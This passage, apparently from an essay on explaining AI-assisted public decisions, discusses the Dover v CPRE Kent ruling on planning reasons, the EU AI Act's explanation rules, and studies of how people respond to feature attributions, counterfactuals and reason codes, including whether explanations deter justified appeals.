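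The countryside charity CPRE Kent challenged the permission. In the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council (Appellant) v CPRE Kent (Respondent)* (2017), all five judges agreed that the permission had to be quashed. They held that reasons can be brief and need to cover only the main issues in dispute, but must not leave "genuine doubt" about what the authority decided and why.

Dover's minutes left such doubt. They recorded a view that fewer homes could make the scheme unviable, and that "effective screening" could minimise the harm to the landscape. They did not record why councillors rejected their advisers' view on viability, or how screening would work when officers had said it would be largely ineffective over time. The minutes also attributed these views to only three councillors, so the judges could not be sure the majority shared them.

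English law requires councils to give reasons for only some of the planning permissions they grant. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in the Dover case, councils must give full reasons when they refuse permission or impose conditions, and since 2014 officers who grant permission themselves have had to record their reasons and any alternatives they rejected. Dover had to give reasons because the scheme needed an environmental impact assessment. The court added that fairness can also require reasons, typically when councillors approve a controversial scheme against their officers' advice and in breach of important policies.

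Most explanation formats would not have helped Dover much. A bare recommendation gives no reasons. A feature attribution might have read "landscape harm −20, economic benefit +35", which does not explain why anyone thought trees would hide the houses. A counterfactual such as "with fewer than 400 homes, the scheme would be unviable" would have addressed one of the disputes, but the council would still have needed evidence for the figure. Similar past cases could have shown whether the council was being consistent, but not which viability report was right. Only prose can explain why an objection fails, and the prose in Dover's minutes did not do so.

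### Whose reasons they are

The UK Supreme Court said that councillors who follow their officers' recommendation may not need to give any further reasons, because judges can normally infer that the councillors agreed with the officers' report. Tools such as PlanAssist draft that report. If an officer signs the draft and councillors follow it, sentences written by a language model could become the council's legal reasons.

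The judgment does not discuss AI, but it suggests that a court would look for the council's reasons rather than for faithfulness to the model. If an officer reads a draft, checks its claims and adopts them, they become her reasons, even if the model reached its recommendation in some other way. A perfectly faithful statement that the model gave landscape harm a low weight would not explain why a low weight was right. If the officer signs the draft without reading it, the published reasons may not be anyone's, and a judge who sees only the finished report would have difficulty noticing.

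The timing of the reasons matters too. Dover's lawyers argued that the council could supply its reasons afterwards, but the judges refused, noting that the council had not tried to do so in the three years since granting permission. A language model could now write a persuasive case for 521 homes in seconds, which makes it more important for councils to record who wrote the reasons and whether they did so before the decision.

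### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for people who use a high-risk AI system and people affected by its use. Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

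Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A display that satisfies Article 13 may therefore not help the organisation comply with Article 86. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, noted that a draft of this right did not specify how to give the explanation. The final version doesn't either, so the Act does not favour attributions, counterfactuals or prose.

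Much of planning probably falls outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention planning permission or land-use plans, so a system that recommends building a clinic on Mill Road or refusing an extension would not usually count as high-risk. The list does include systems that assign pupils to schools, assess people's eligibility for essential public services, or allocate work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. The last group could include some shift-planning software. Forecasting how many school places a district needs is different from assigning pupils, because a forecast does not decide which child gets a place.

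The list also includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but Article 86 does not cover them. A listed system may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act does not govern an English council's decision on a local application.

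### What legal experts made of the displays

EU data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would help people use such rights. The study used nine questionnaires and six interviews about a hypothetical bank that used AI to approve or refuse loans. The experts saw SHAP values, counterfactuals and rules.

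The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged an explanation largely by whether it would allow the customer to exercise her rights. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the law.

State and colleagues argue that people need the reasons, the logic and the "normative basis" of a decision, meaning the rule or standard that justifies it. SHAP values don't include that basis. A refused applicant might see that the depth of her extension lowered her score by 15 points, but not which policy limits depth or whether the officer applied it correctly. The study was small and concerned a private bank, which may want to keep its criteria secret. A council's policies are already public, so it could easily name the relevant policy beside each entry in the explanation.

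### How people respond to reasons

Lawyers look for grounds to contest a decision, but most members of the public will read the decision letter and form an opinion. Henning and Langenbach measured how fair people thought public decisions were. They showed 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education, three cases: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's degree.

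Half of the groups read that a human had made the decisions, and the other half read that a machine had. Some participants saw only the outcome or a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations. Others saw the general criteria, either alone or with a causal or counterfactual explanation of the individual case.

Participants generally rated machine decisions as less fair than human ones. Reasons about the individual case raised the ratings more than general criteria did. They also helped machine decisions more than human ones, in some cases nearly closing the gap. This suggests that a council should quote its policy and explain how it applies to the particular extension.

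The counterfactual version also included the general criteria, so the study can't show how people would react to a counterfactual alone. The explanations were also written for the study instead of taken from a working system. A specific but false reason, like the ones Kuhl and Bush gave their hiring managers, might have raised the ratings just as much.

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes a study that asked 859 UK adults to imagine they had lost a court case decided with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 out of 7, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the explanation of how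 the AI worked, and to 4.33 with the explanation of its recommendation.

People who are refused may also want to apply again. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos measured whether explanations helped with this. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had refused an internship. They read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

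Some letters contained a counterfactual and others "reason codes", a list of the factors that had counted most. Participants were accepted at similar rates with both formats. But the algorithm had no data on when the university offered each course, and when the course suggested by the counterfactual fitted badly with the timetable, participants given counterfactuals were accepted later than those given reason codes. They seem to have followed the suggestion instead of looking for a quicker route.

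Further experiments did not find a clearly better format. Adding the size of each factor's contribution, as a feature attribution does, did not significantly improve on reason codes. Giving two counterfactuals instead of one led to more acceptances than reason codes, but the students still got in later when the timetable was awkward. Even so, participants liked reason codes least in every experiment.

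Planning applicants also have information that the system lacks. Suppose a refusal letter says the council would have approved an extension if it had been a metre shorter in length. The applicant needs the full length for her disabled father's bedroom, but could easily lower the roof. A letter that listed length, height and loss of light as the main problems might lead her to a design that suits everyone. She would still have to work out how much to lower the roof, so a council could reasonably give her both the list and several examples of designs it would have approved.

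### Fewer appeals, but which ones?

UCD Smurfit School presents both greater trust and the fall in intention to appeal as benefits. Fewer appeals can be a benefit, because appeals cost money and delay building work, and an applicant who understands a sound refusal may save months by changing her plans. But some refusals are wrong, and an explanation that makes people less likely to appeal may leave those refusals in place.

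The number of appeals can't show which has happened. Suppose a council makes 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. Without an explanation, 40% of applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was right. A reassuring explanation lowers this to 30% in both groups. An informative one helps people find mistakes, so 60% of those wrongly refused appeal, but only 20% of the others do:

| | No explanation | Reassuring | Informative |
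|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong refusals (of 20) | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Appeals against right refusals (of 80) | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| All appeals | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| Share of appeals that are justified | 20% | 20% | 43% |

Both explanations reduce appeals by about the same amount. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring one leaves two more mistakes unchallenged, while the informative one exposes four more mistakes. If inspectors usually decide correctly, a council could tell the two apart by the share of appeals that succeed, which would rise only with the informative explanation.

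The court study gives some reason to worry that explanations could discourage justified appeals. A general explanation of how an AI works does little to help people find mistakes in their own cases, yet it lowered intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the outcome. The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel respected, but a person can feel respected by a letter that contains a serious error. The press release does not compare correct decisions with mistaken ones, and people who intend to appeal may not do so, so the effect on justified appeals remains unknown.

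Counterfactuals could discourage justified appeals in another way. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that researchers studying re-application assume the applicant has to change something, and don't consider whether the decision itself was wrong. An applicant who is told "A metre shorter and we would have approved it" may redraw her plans when she should be challenging the measurement because the officer measured from the wrong wall.

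The judges in both rulings valued reasons partly because reasons help people challenge decisions. In the Dover case, the UK Supreme Court relied on an earlier judgment about a prisoner who had not seen the Home Secretary's reasoning and so could not tell whether it contained a mistake. The environmental rules that Dover broke also required the council to publish information about how to challenge the decision. A council could include this information in every refusal letter, along with the measurement and the policy it relied on, so that the applicant can check them.
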